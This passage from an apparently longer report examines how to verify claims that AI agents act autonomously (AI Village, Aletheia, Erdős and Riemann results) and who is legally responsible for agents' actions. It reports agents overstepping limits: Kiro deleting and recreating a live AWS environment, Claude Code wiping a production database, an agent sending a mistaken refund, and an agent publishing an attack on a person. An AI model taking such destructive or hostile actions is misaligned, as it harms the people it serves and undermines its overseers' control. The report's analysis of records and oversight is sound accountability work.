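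With the version history of SOUL.md, including the date and author of every change, investigators could tell whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines. They could also check whether the published file is the one the agent had on 11 February. The agent published its own copy, which matches the operator's except for a few missing lines at the end, but neither copy shows when the text was written. The version history could not rule out a directed attack, since an operator can order one without editing the file.

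Shambaugh had asked for this history before the operator came forward, but he received only one version. The operator was unsure when two of the lines appeared, which suggests that they may not have kept a history.

If the operator released both records now, outsiders would still have to trust that nobody had edited them. Records that outsiders could have followed while the agent was running would be more convincing. Copies from the model providers would be too, but the operator regularly switched providers, so no one company is likely to have the whole exchange. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified. Without knowing the model, outsiders can't test how often it writes an attack when given the same personality file and the same rejection.

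## Checking claims of autonomy with open interfaces and published records

Outsiders can check whether a person prompted an agent in AI Village, whereas on Moltbook they had to guess from posting times. AI Village is run by a charity, which puts AI agents in a group chat, gives each one a computer and sets them a goal, such as organising a park clean-up or selling merchandise. The project began on 1 April 2025 with four agents and has grown to more than 15. The agents now work eight hours every weekday, according to AI Village.

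Viewers of the AI Village can watch the agents work, read their group chat and see their saved memories. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that when the agents worked 20 hours a week, staff usually sent one message to set a goal and one to four more during the week to steer them. These messages appear in the chat, so viewers can check whether an agent changed course by itself or just after someone told it to.

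The record for the first five months needs more careful reading. Until August 2025 any viewer could write in the chat, and people got stuck agents moving again, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. An impressive result from June 2025 may have begun with a stranger's hint. After staff closed the chat to viewers, they felt confident that the agents had invented their own strategies, though Binksmith qualifies this with "probably" because the agents also browse the web and receive email. An emailed suggestion wouldn't appear in the chat, so a viewer would have to find it in the agent's inbox or transcript.

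Staff can also influence the agents without sending a message. They write the part of each prompt that describes the agent's situation and tools, and it includes a reminder of the current goal. Some models get extra instructions, such as a rule against Gemini agents making more than one tool call in a response. If staff changed such a rule, the agents might behave differently with nothing in the chat to explain it.

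Staff approval also affects what the public sees. Before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a site meant for people, it must tell staff the recipient and the text, and they allow the message only if they think it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Staff introduced this rule because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. The messages that strangers receive therefore reflect the staff's judgment as well as the agents' manners. Replies and messages to AIs outside the project need no approval, so they are better evidence of what the agents do unsupervised.

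Observers can use the memory record to correct a mistaken account of what an agent did. Every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember and then starts a fresh session. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. Binksmith mentions that an agent sometimes drops the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. Successive versions of the memory would show that the agent had lost this information. Without them, observers could mistake the loss for a decision to stop tweeting or an order from staff.

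AI Village has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, but probably few people have read much of them. Fifteen agents produce 300 agent-hours of activity a week if each works 20 hours, and 600 if each works 40. Binksmith admits that the staff miss a great deal. The archive is most useful for testing a specific claim, such as an agent's report that it sent certain emails.

### Interaction cards

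Public claims about AI in mathematics often come with much less to inspect. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate what their systems did. Mathematicians have one too, because crediting AI brings their own papers more attention.

One paper describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that proposes a solution to a mathematical problem, then checks and revises it until the checker approves or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. The paper proposes grading results separately for autonomy, from H (primarily human) through C (collaboration) to A (essentially autonomous), and for mathematical significance, from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). Separate grades stop an autonomous answer to an easy question from passing as a major discovery. The paper also proposes a human-AI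 interaction card, a short list of what the people and the AI each contributed, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs.

One card, with six entries, covers a paper on eigenweights, which are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. A person asks Aletheia to calculate the eigenweights for groups of type A, one of the standard families of symmetry groups. Aletheia returns a "fully correct solution", and the card lists the techniques it used. The person then asks about type C and later type D, and Aletheia solves both by adapting the same techniques. The team grades the result A2, meaning essentially autonomous and good enough to publish.

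The card supports that grade fairly well. All three human entries are questions, and a sceptic can read the raw prompts to check that none contained a hint. But the card begins too late to show how people came to ask those questions. According to the paper, one family of eigenweights, whose values the mathematicians already knew, had been a problem in an internal benchmark. No model could solve it at first. When one did, the mathematicians liked its solution better than their own and decided to try the general case. The team also says that such successes were rare, and that the AI made no progress by itself on most of the problems in the wider benchmarking effort. Someone who saw only the card might overestimate how often such questions lead to solutions.

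Other cards also leave out human choices. In a collaboration on inequalities about networks, Aletheia supplied an outline and several key ideas, and two mathematicians turned it into a proof. A footnote in their paper says they gave the same prompt to other models and found only Aletheia's output useful. The card doesn't mention this selection, though recognising the useful answer takes expertise. For a third paper, the team says in one place that the exchange was clean enough to fit on a card and in another that it was "too messy to replicate exactly". The raw files matter more than the cards, which are summaries written by people with a stake in the result.

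### Counting the failures

The team's largest experiment shows why the record should include failures. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Potentially correct answers from Aletheia | 212 |
| Answers that experts could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
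| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to what Erdős meant | 13 |
| New solutions, counting partial ones | 4 |

"AI solves four open Erdős problems" and "AI solves 0.6% of the Erdős problems it tried" describe the same experiment. Aletheia found the four solutions but did not identify them as the ones worth keeping. People had to reject 137 flawed answers and another 50 that were valid only under a reading Erdős hadn't intended.

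The detailed record also corrects a mistake in the paper. The text refers to four autonomous solutions but names five problems. A table in the paper lists the extra one, number 935, among the problems that somebody had already solved.

When a solution turned out to exist already, the team searched Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure the model had not copied it from a source. The team acknowledges that the model could still have absorbed the solution during training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". An agent can therefore work without any human help and still get its main idea from a person the logs don't name.

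### A test with a deadline

First Proof is an attempt to get better evidence. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* traces it to academics' frustration with companies that announced mathematical results without transparency. On 5 February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten problems from their own research. AI systems had until the end of 13 February to solve them, when the mathematicians would publish the answers.

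Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, describe how they kept people out of the process. They pasted in the problems unchanged, passed each answer through a checking prompt written in advance, and never asked Aletheia to clarify anything. They consider it arguable whether a clarifying question would have broken the rules. Such a question need not contain any mathematics, but at this level only an expert knows which step to ask about.

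Their headline result is six problems solved out of ten. It combines two versions of the agent, which ran on different models.

| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| Total | 4 | 5 |

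Neither version solved six problems by itself. People chose a preferred answer for each problem, and the team says this choice drew on its own expertise. Nobody edited the six proofs, so the selection does not diminish them. But a user who ran one version once, without an expert to choose between answers, should expect four or five correct solutions. In a separate effort, two people solved problem 10 by sampling outputs from a public Gemini model and combining the best ones, which the team rightly describes as not strictly autonomous.

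The team couldn't publish its solutions before the deadline, so it emailed them to the organisers 52 minutes beforehand, as the lead organiser later confirmed in public. This was a simple and effective way to show that the official answers had not helped Aletheia, but a small slip weakened the record. The team had labelled version B's answer to problem 10 as version A's and left out A's own answer, so the email doesn't prove that A had solved the problem in time. The public archive also needs some care. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a paper on AI and formal mathematics, notes that the archive's description identifies two outputs that Aletheia did not produce.

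### Agents4Science

An interaction card suits a project with a handful of exchanges. For research that involves thousands of exchanges, a simpler option is to ask the authors how much the AI did at each stage. Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, tried this with papers that had an AI as first author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, explain that authors had to choose one of four categories for each stage of their work:

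- A: people did at least 95%;
- B: people did between 50% and 95%;
- C: AI did between 50% and 95%;
- D: AI did at least 95%.

The stages were forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the data and writing the paper. People were more involved in the earlier stages, and AI did more of the analysis and writing. A single autonomy score would have hidden this difference.

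The conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. Authors reported category D at every stage for 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, which the organisers take as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. However, these percentages correspond to only about 59 submissions and seven acceptances. Roughly 12% of the fully AI-driven papers were accepted, compared with 21% of the rest, and with numbers this small, this gap could easily be chance. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage hardly differed, at 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

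The categories also depend on the authors' honesty and on what they think 95% means. An author who spends ten minutes rejecting nine bad hypotheses has typed very little but may have made the most important decision in the project. One author might call that 5% of the work and another 50%. Most journals forbid AI authors, and Bianchi and colleagues note that researchers often hide how they use AI. But at a conference that required an AI first author, researchers were presumably tempted to exaggerate the AI's share.

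The organisers could check references without relying on the authors. Their software searched for every cited work and found no suspicious references in about 44% of submissions, while the others had at least one reference it couldn't match. This is weak evidence of who wrote a given sentence, but it suggests that in many cases no person had checked the references. The organisers recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist. The checklist would be more convincing if authors also had to keep the transcripts, so that an editor could compare a few of the forms with the logs.

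### The unit distance disproof

By 2026, when AI was solving famous problems, the published records varied a great deal. The proofs are correct, but that doesn't show who contributed which part.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected this maximum to grow only slightly faster than $n$. OpenAI (2026) says its model solved the problem autonomously, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* attributes the result to "a straightforward query to a chatbot".

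*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and other outside mathematicians, nine in all, gives a simpler version of the proof. They say in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex to improve the exposition. They use "AI proof" to mean the edited file. Smithsonian magazine reports that OpenAI released a rewritten proof and a "rewritten summary" of the model's reasoning, but not the original output. Readers therefore can't compare the versions to confirm that the editing changed only the presentation.

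The published accounts do allow a reasonable division of credit.

| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Posing the problem | Erdős, in 1946 |
| Giving it to the model | OpenAI, as part of a collection of Erdős problems |
| The counterexample and its first proof | The model |
| Clearer exposition | People using Codex |
| A simpler proof that needs only one prime number where the model used several | Will Sawin, after reading the model's proof, with the other outside mathematicians |
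| An explicit figure for how far the count exceeds Erdős's prediction | Sawin |

On this account, it is fair to say that the AI made the central discovery on its own. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, says that the original proof was completely valid but that people improved it significantly.

How selective OpenAI was is less clear. "In one shot" describes how the model produced this proof, not how many times OpenAI tried. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in one run, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

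$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 100$, this is about 87%. Each success would still be a one-shot proof. OpenAI later measured its models' success rates on the problem with different amounts of computing power, which helps to show whether the result was a fluke. But its announcement doesn't say how many other Erdős problems were in the collection or how many of those the model failed to solve. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from attempting whole lists of problems and solving some of them, so the length of the list is an important part of the record.

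### The Riemann hypothesis and a disputed proof

News reports disagreed about whether AI or a person had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Euronews credited AI in the headline *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). A day later, Williams (2026) credited a person in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

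*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement in which the mathematician, Levent Alpöge, describes discovering the proof "working with Claude". *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises his longer account, in which he began in an easier mathematical setting and then steered the work towards another that might let them combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On the scale proposed for Aletheia, this would be a collaboration, so both headlines leave out an essential contributor.

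Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and confirmed that the steps were valid. The code is an unusually good record of the proof, but it is poor evidence of whether a person or a model thought of each step, because the checkers test only whether the step follows from earlier ones. A human-readable version might have helped to show where the main ideas enter. However, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The evidence on who contributed what is therefore mainly his own account. That account is credible because he had little to gain by crediting Claude with the crucial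 step, although he works for the company that makes Claude.

Human encouragement may have contributed to an earlier result by Claude on the Riemann zeta function. Somebody had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude proved a different theorem. Anthropic discloses that Claude was sceptical of the finding at first and reached the result after "some encouraging prompts". It published Claude's paper, a formal version of the proof and Claude's explanation of how it got there. Encouragement contains no mathematics, so the result might still count as autonomous under First Proof's guidelines. But if Claude would otherwise have given up, the encouragement was one of the causes of the result. Replaying the run without those prompts would test how much they mattered better than Claude's own explanation does.

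The record matters most when people dispute where a proof came from. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins were already circulating among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called the result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" but, Scientific American reports, suggested in the same statement that its origins might be murkier than they seemed.

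Checking the proof again can't show whether its main idea came from the model, an employee or somebody else's unpublished work, because the proof would be equally valid in each case. The useful evidence would be the complete prompts, a list of the documents the model could read and dated copies of its first outputs. OpenAI's denial and Buckmaster's doubts both come from interested parties, since Buckmaster had been working on the same problem and later announced a stronger result with Alpöge.

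### A checklist for claims of autonomy

Researchers have begun to standardise this kind of disclosure. *ACORN* (2026), a checklist for research that used AI coding agents, lists details to report, such as the model's identifier and the context the agent worked with. The coding agent fills in most of the form, which saves time, and the study's authors confirm and complete it. They should check the agent's answers against the logs.

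Anyone who hears that an AI did something on its own can ask six questions:

1. Does the record cover every run, or only selected ones? If people selected the runs, it matters whether they could have done so without knowing the subject.
2. Are the prompts complete? They should include the system prompt, any saved memory and any documents the model received. A one-line summary of a question can easily leave out a hint.
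3. Does the record mark every human intervention, with its time? Encouragement and requests for clarification count. So do approvals, although an approval log is weak evidence that anyone looked closely.
4. How many attempts failed? The count should include problems that the AI never solved as well as failed runs on the problem it did solve.
5. What did the harness contribute? Binksmith gives the example of harnesses built specially for playing Pokémon, where it is hard to tell how much of the problem a clever programmer has already solved. AI Village tested its own harness by running a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different one, and staff noticed no major difference over four months.
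6. Does somebody independent have a dated copy? The best time to send one is before anyone knows whether the answer is right, when there is little reason to tidy the record.

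## Deciding who answers for the action: legal duties to keep records and rules of responsibility

A complete record of the refund would show that nobody at the wholesaler ordered or approved the $480 payment. The wholesaler would still owe the customer $480, because paying the wrong person doesn't normally clear a debt. The customer can make that case with a bank statement and doesn't need to know about the note, the supplier or the model.

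The detailed evidence matters more afterwards, when the wholesaler wants to know whether it can recover the money from someone else and whether an employee did anything wrong. It also matters when the injured person has to prove that a product was defective.

### Whose act it was

An agent can't own money or be sued, so the law attributes its actions to a person or a company. Under the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, an automated system's actions are attributed according to any procedure the parties to a contract agreed on. If they agreed on none, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if no human reviewed it. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but this one is a good guide to how lawyers approach the problem.

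The model law makes an exception for actions that a party could not reasonably have expected from its own system. The other party can't rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the action could not reasonably have been expected. Suppose the returns agent offered a customer $48,000 for goods that had cost $480. The customer could not plausibly claim to have taken the offer seriously, and the wholesaler could use the agent's settings and past refunds to show that it had no reason to expect such an offer.

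A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special statute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

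Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's wrong answer and had bought his tickets relying on it, so the tribunal didn't need to find out why the chatbot had given that answer. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that misstates a policy is a simpler case than an agent that sends money. Still, anyone who argues that an agent answers for itself now has to explain the ruling against Air Canada.

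Australia may put the same principle into legislation. A parliamentary committee published its final report on AI on 24 November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, paraphrases Recommendation 22 as saying that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent carries out a task for which they would otherwise be responsible. Neely concludes that businesses should build their records before the first complaint, since afterwards they will have only the agent's account.

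### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are parts of regulated products such as medical devices, and others are stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The requirement would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but it would not cover the wholesaler's returns agent, even if the wholesaler traded in the EU.

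The duties fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
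| Article 14 | Provider, through the system's design | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the starting date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, and for systems in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Many guides still give the old date of August 2026 for stand-alone systems. The amendments did not change the wording of the four provisions in the table.

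A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from these rules unless its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A hiring agent that a private company starts using in November 2027 could therefore run for years without a legal duty to log. Its provider will probably replace the underlying model in that time, and it is unclear whether a new model in the same harness counts as a significant change in design.

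Article 12 also requires much less than an investigator would want. The logs have to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and to support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article doesn't mention prompts, approvals or saved notes. It lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A hiring agent's log could satisfy the article without showing who had told the agent to reject applicants with gaps in their employment.

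The rules on human oversight also leave a gap between being able to oversee a system and proving that someone did. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company could meet these requirements on paper with a reviewer who approves nearly everything, so an investigator would still want tests with planted errors or records of the reviewer's edits.

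Besanson suggests using enforced checks to carry out a duty such as Article 14. The resulting trace would show whether the agent followed the rule somebody wrote. As Besanson acknowledges, it can't settle whether that rule interprets the law correctly.

The phrase "under its control" may be a problem for agents, because their records are often split among several companies. The provider of a hiring agent, for example, may have the harness's logs but not the model company's copy of the context. The Act requires the provider and its suppliers of models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Under the 2026 amendments, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. To help with attribution, the agreement should cover the identifiers of individual model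 calls and how long the model company keeps each one.

Six months is the minimum retention period for logs. Both retention articles require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, subject to other laws such as those on data protection. If an agent acts on old notes, its logs may need to be kept for much longer.

### How a missing log can count against its keeper

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives companies a stronger reason to keep records. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that each member state must pass. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on somebody else's server, and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence.

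The directive wouldn't cover the refund. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work, but not for a purely financial loss such as money sent to the wrong account.

Suppose instead that a company sells an agent that tidies people's files, and in March 2027 the agent deletes a customer's family photographs. The customer would normally have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but the evidence is on the company's servers. The directive deals with this in stages:

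1. The customer presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a storage service's record that the agent's account deleted the files.
2. At the customer's request, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, within limits that are necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the agent was defective.
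4. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

The customer would still have to prove that the defect caused the loss. But under the directive, once a product counts as defective, the court also presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.

A refusal to hand over a transcript clearly triggers the presumption. It is less clear what happens if the transcript never existed or an automatic routine deleted it before the dispute, because the duty covers only evidence the defendant has. Two other rules may then help the claimant. First, a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without legally required logging equipment. This rule would matter for high-risk systems once the AI Act's duties apply, but probably not for a file-tidying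 agent. Second, a court must presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant has shown that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

The missing log may hurt the company most when it tries to rebut a presumption. Perhaps the customer had typed "delete everything from before 2020" and forgotten about it. The company could probably win if it could produce that prompt, but without the log it would have to ask the court to accept a convenient account with no record to support it.

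A log kept for only the six-month minimum is unlikely to last long enough for a liability claim. Claimants have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The company's liability normally ends only ten years after the product went on the market. Keeping full transcripts for ten years would be excessive and could break data protection law. A company could reasonably keep versions, settings and hashes for that long, and full transcripts for a shorter time unless someone complains.

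The court can also require a party to present complex evidence in an understandable form. An agent's transcript may run to millions of tokens, so the court will often receive a summary written by the company or by another AI. The Hugging Face inquiry found that an AI reader can adopt the viewpoint of the agent it is reading about, so the claimant's expert should be able to check the summary against the original transcript.

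### The position in the United States

American contract law had rules for automated systems long before language models. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) accepts such contracts as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Neither statute specifies who ultimately pays when an agent makes a mistake.

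Under a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault, and logs are still useful for these defences.

The rule on lost records in federal courts is more lenient than the EU directive's. The duty to preserve electronic records starts when a party should expect a lawsuit. If the party then loses records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, the court can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. But it can assume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them.

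If the customer complained on 14 June and threatened to sue, a wholesaler using OpenClaw's default settings would already have lost the session of 12 June, probably without legal consequences. But it would then have to save the session of 1 June. If somebody let automatic deletion continue until July, a court could hold this against the company.

In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, proposed a project on a more basic problem, the identity and authorisation of AI agents, which includes linking an agent's actions to the authority behind them. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so ignoring it wouldn't in itself break the law. But courts often consider accepted practice when they decide whether someone took reasonable care, so an operator whose agents all share one service account may find that arrangement harder to defend once NIST recommends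 something better.

### The Kiro outage

A dispute at Amazon shows how people can agree on most of the facts and still disagree about the cause. In December 2025, Cost Explorer went down in one of the two mainland China regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Customers use the tool to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report, whose four sources described a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

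In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. But the newspaper reported that AWS had treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and given the tools the same permissions, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

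Both explanations can be true. Kiro chose to delete the environment as its repair, and its permissions were broad enough to allow that. As with the refund note and the missing approval step, the outage wouldn't have happened without both conditions, so naming either one as the cause is a choice about what to emphasise.

Amazon's argument about other tools shows only that the permissions would have let a person do the same damage, not that a person would have done it. To test that, Amazon could run Kiro repeatedly on a copy of the environment and give some engineers the same problem. If most of the engineers also deleted the environment, Kiro's choice would explain little. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

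"User error" also doesn't identify the user. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set the permissions, and may not have known if they were broader than expected. The history of the access settings would identify the person who granted the permissions, and Kiro's transcript would show whether the engineer had approved the deletion or switched off the default request for authorisation. Amazon wrote an internal review, but the public has only the company's summary and the anonymous accounts. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests a weakness in the company's process as well as one person's mistake.

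The two sides also disagreed about how many outages there had been. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened in another part of Amazon. In March 2026 the company published a second correction, about outages of its shopping site, which said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that somebody removed the reference before a meeting. The removal might have corrected a mistake or hidden an embarrassing fact, and a version history with the editor's reason would help to settle which.

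Amazon answers to the customers who couldn't use Cost Explorer whether the engineer or the agent was at fault, because it employed the engineer, set the permissions and made the agent. But Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies. If one of them had the same outage, that company would bear the loss if the cause was "user error", while Amazon might bear some of it if the agent was at fault. Amazon therefore has a commercial interest in how people classify this incident.

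### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains why an organisation might settle on "user error" too quickly. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in Elish's comparison the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Investigators at first put much of the blame on the operators. The refund service's "accepted" likewise did not confirm that the refund had gone through.

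Elish warns against assuming that the person closest to an accident controlled it, but that person can still be at fault. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, let Claude Code update a website and lost the live database, including years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the agent to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. He had chosen how much freedom to give it and could have reviewed the changes, so his acceptance of responsibility seems fair.

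Telling the two situations apart requires records of what the person could see, what they could change and how much time they had.

### Holding the operator liable

A simpler approach is to make the operator liable to the victim, no matter how autonomously the agent acted. The operator chose to use the agent, benefits from its work and can limit what it does. The operator also has most of the records and can buy insurance. If autonomy were a defence, an operator could reduce its liability by supervising less, and a company with no logs might do better in court than one whose logs showed that someone had carelessly approved the action.

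Rules based on negligence can leave the victim with nobody to claim from. In a policy brief, the European think tank interface expects existing product liability and negligence law to cover agents, but points out that it may be hard to hold anyone accountable when neither the developer nor the user intended or reasonably foresaw the harm. Operator liability avoids this problem because the victim has to prove only that the operator's agent caused the loss.

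The main objection is that the operator may be a small business that can't inspect the model or negotiate its supplier's terms. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, argues that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the companies that deploy their systems, and that responsibility for preventing harm should rest with those best able to prevent it. That is the developer when the harm comes from a flaw in the model, but probably the operator when it comes from a missing spending limit.

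This is a good argument for letting the operator recover money from the developer, and for restricting contracts that rule this out. It is a weaker argument for making the victim wait while the two companies argue over who should pay, because the victim knows whose agent caused the harm but usually can't tell a fault in the model from one in the settings.

Operator liability is compatible with Elish's warning as long as the operator is an organisation. The company pays, and its employees are responsible only for what they personally controlled. The company may still pass the blame down by disciplining whoever clicked "approve", so employees need access to the records too. The two ideas are harder to reconcile when the operator is one person, like the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, who was also the nearest human. But holding that person liable wouldn't make them a scapegoat for somebody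 else's decisions, because they had written or at least accepted the agent's rules and left it running for six days after the attack.

### Who answers for the refund

Under these rules, the wholesaler answers to the customer whether the agent, the note or Alice was the main cause. The remaining question is who might in turn have to answer to the wholesaler.

| Party | What it might have to answer for | Evidence that matters most |
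|---|---|---|
| Recipient of the $480 | Returning money received by mistake | The bank's record of the payment |
| Alice | Any carelessness in her instruction of 1 June | Her exact words, her training and whether she saw the note |
| Whoever configured the agent | The lack of an enforced approval step | The history of the settings and the company's own policy |
| Supplier | Probably nothing, since its email described its own practice | The original email |
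| Company that supplied the harness or the model | A fault in what it supplied, within the limits of the contract | Replays, the versions in use and the contract |

The wholesaler should ask the recipient for the money first, since it can do so without proving why the agent made the mistake. Elish's warning applies most clearly to Alice. The access token and the stored prompt both have her name on them, but neither is evidence that she could have prevented the refund.

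The person who configured the agent had more control. Neely describes a product demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could issue refunds only below $25. An $18 refund went through, and the software blocked a $40 one regardless of the model's output. A limit like this would have prevented the supplier's sentence from removing the need for approval. If the wholesaler's policy required approval for every refund and an administrator forgot to enforce it, the administrator made a mistake, but if management had dropped the check to save time, management is responsible. Only the history of the settings would show which of these happened, and if the wholesaler hadn't kept it, Alice would be the only person named in the file.
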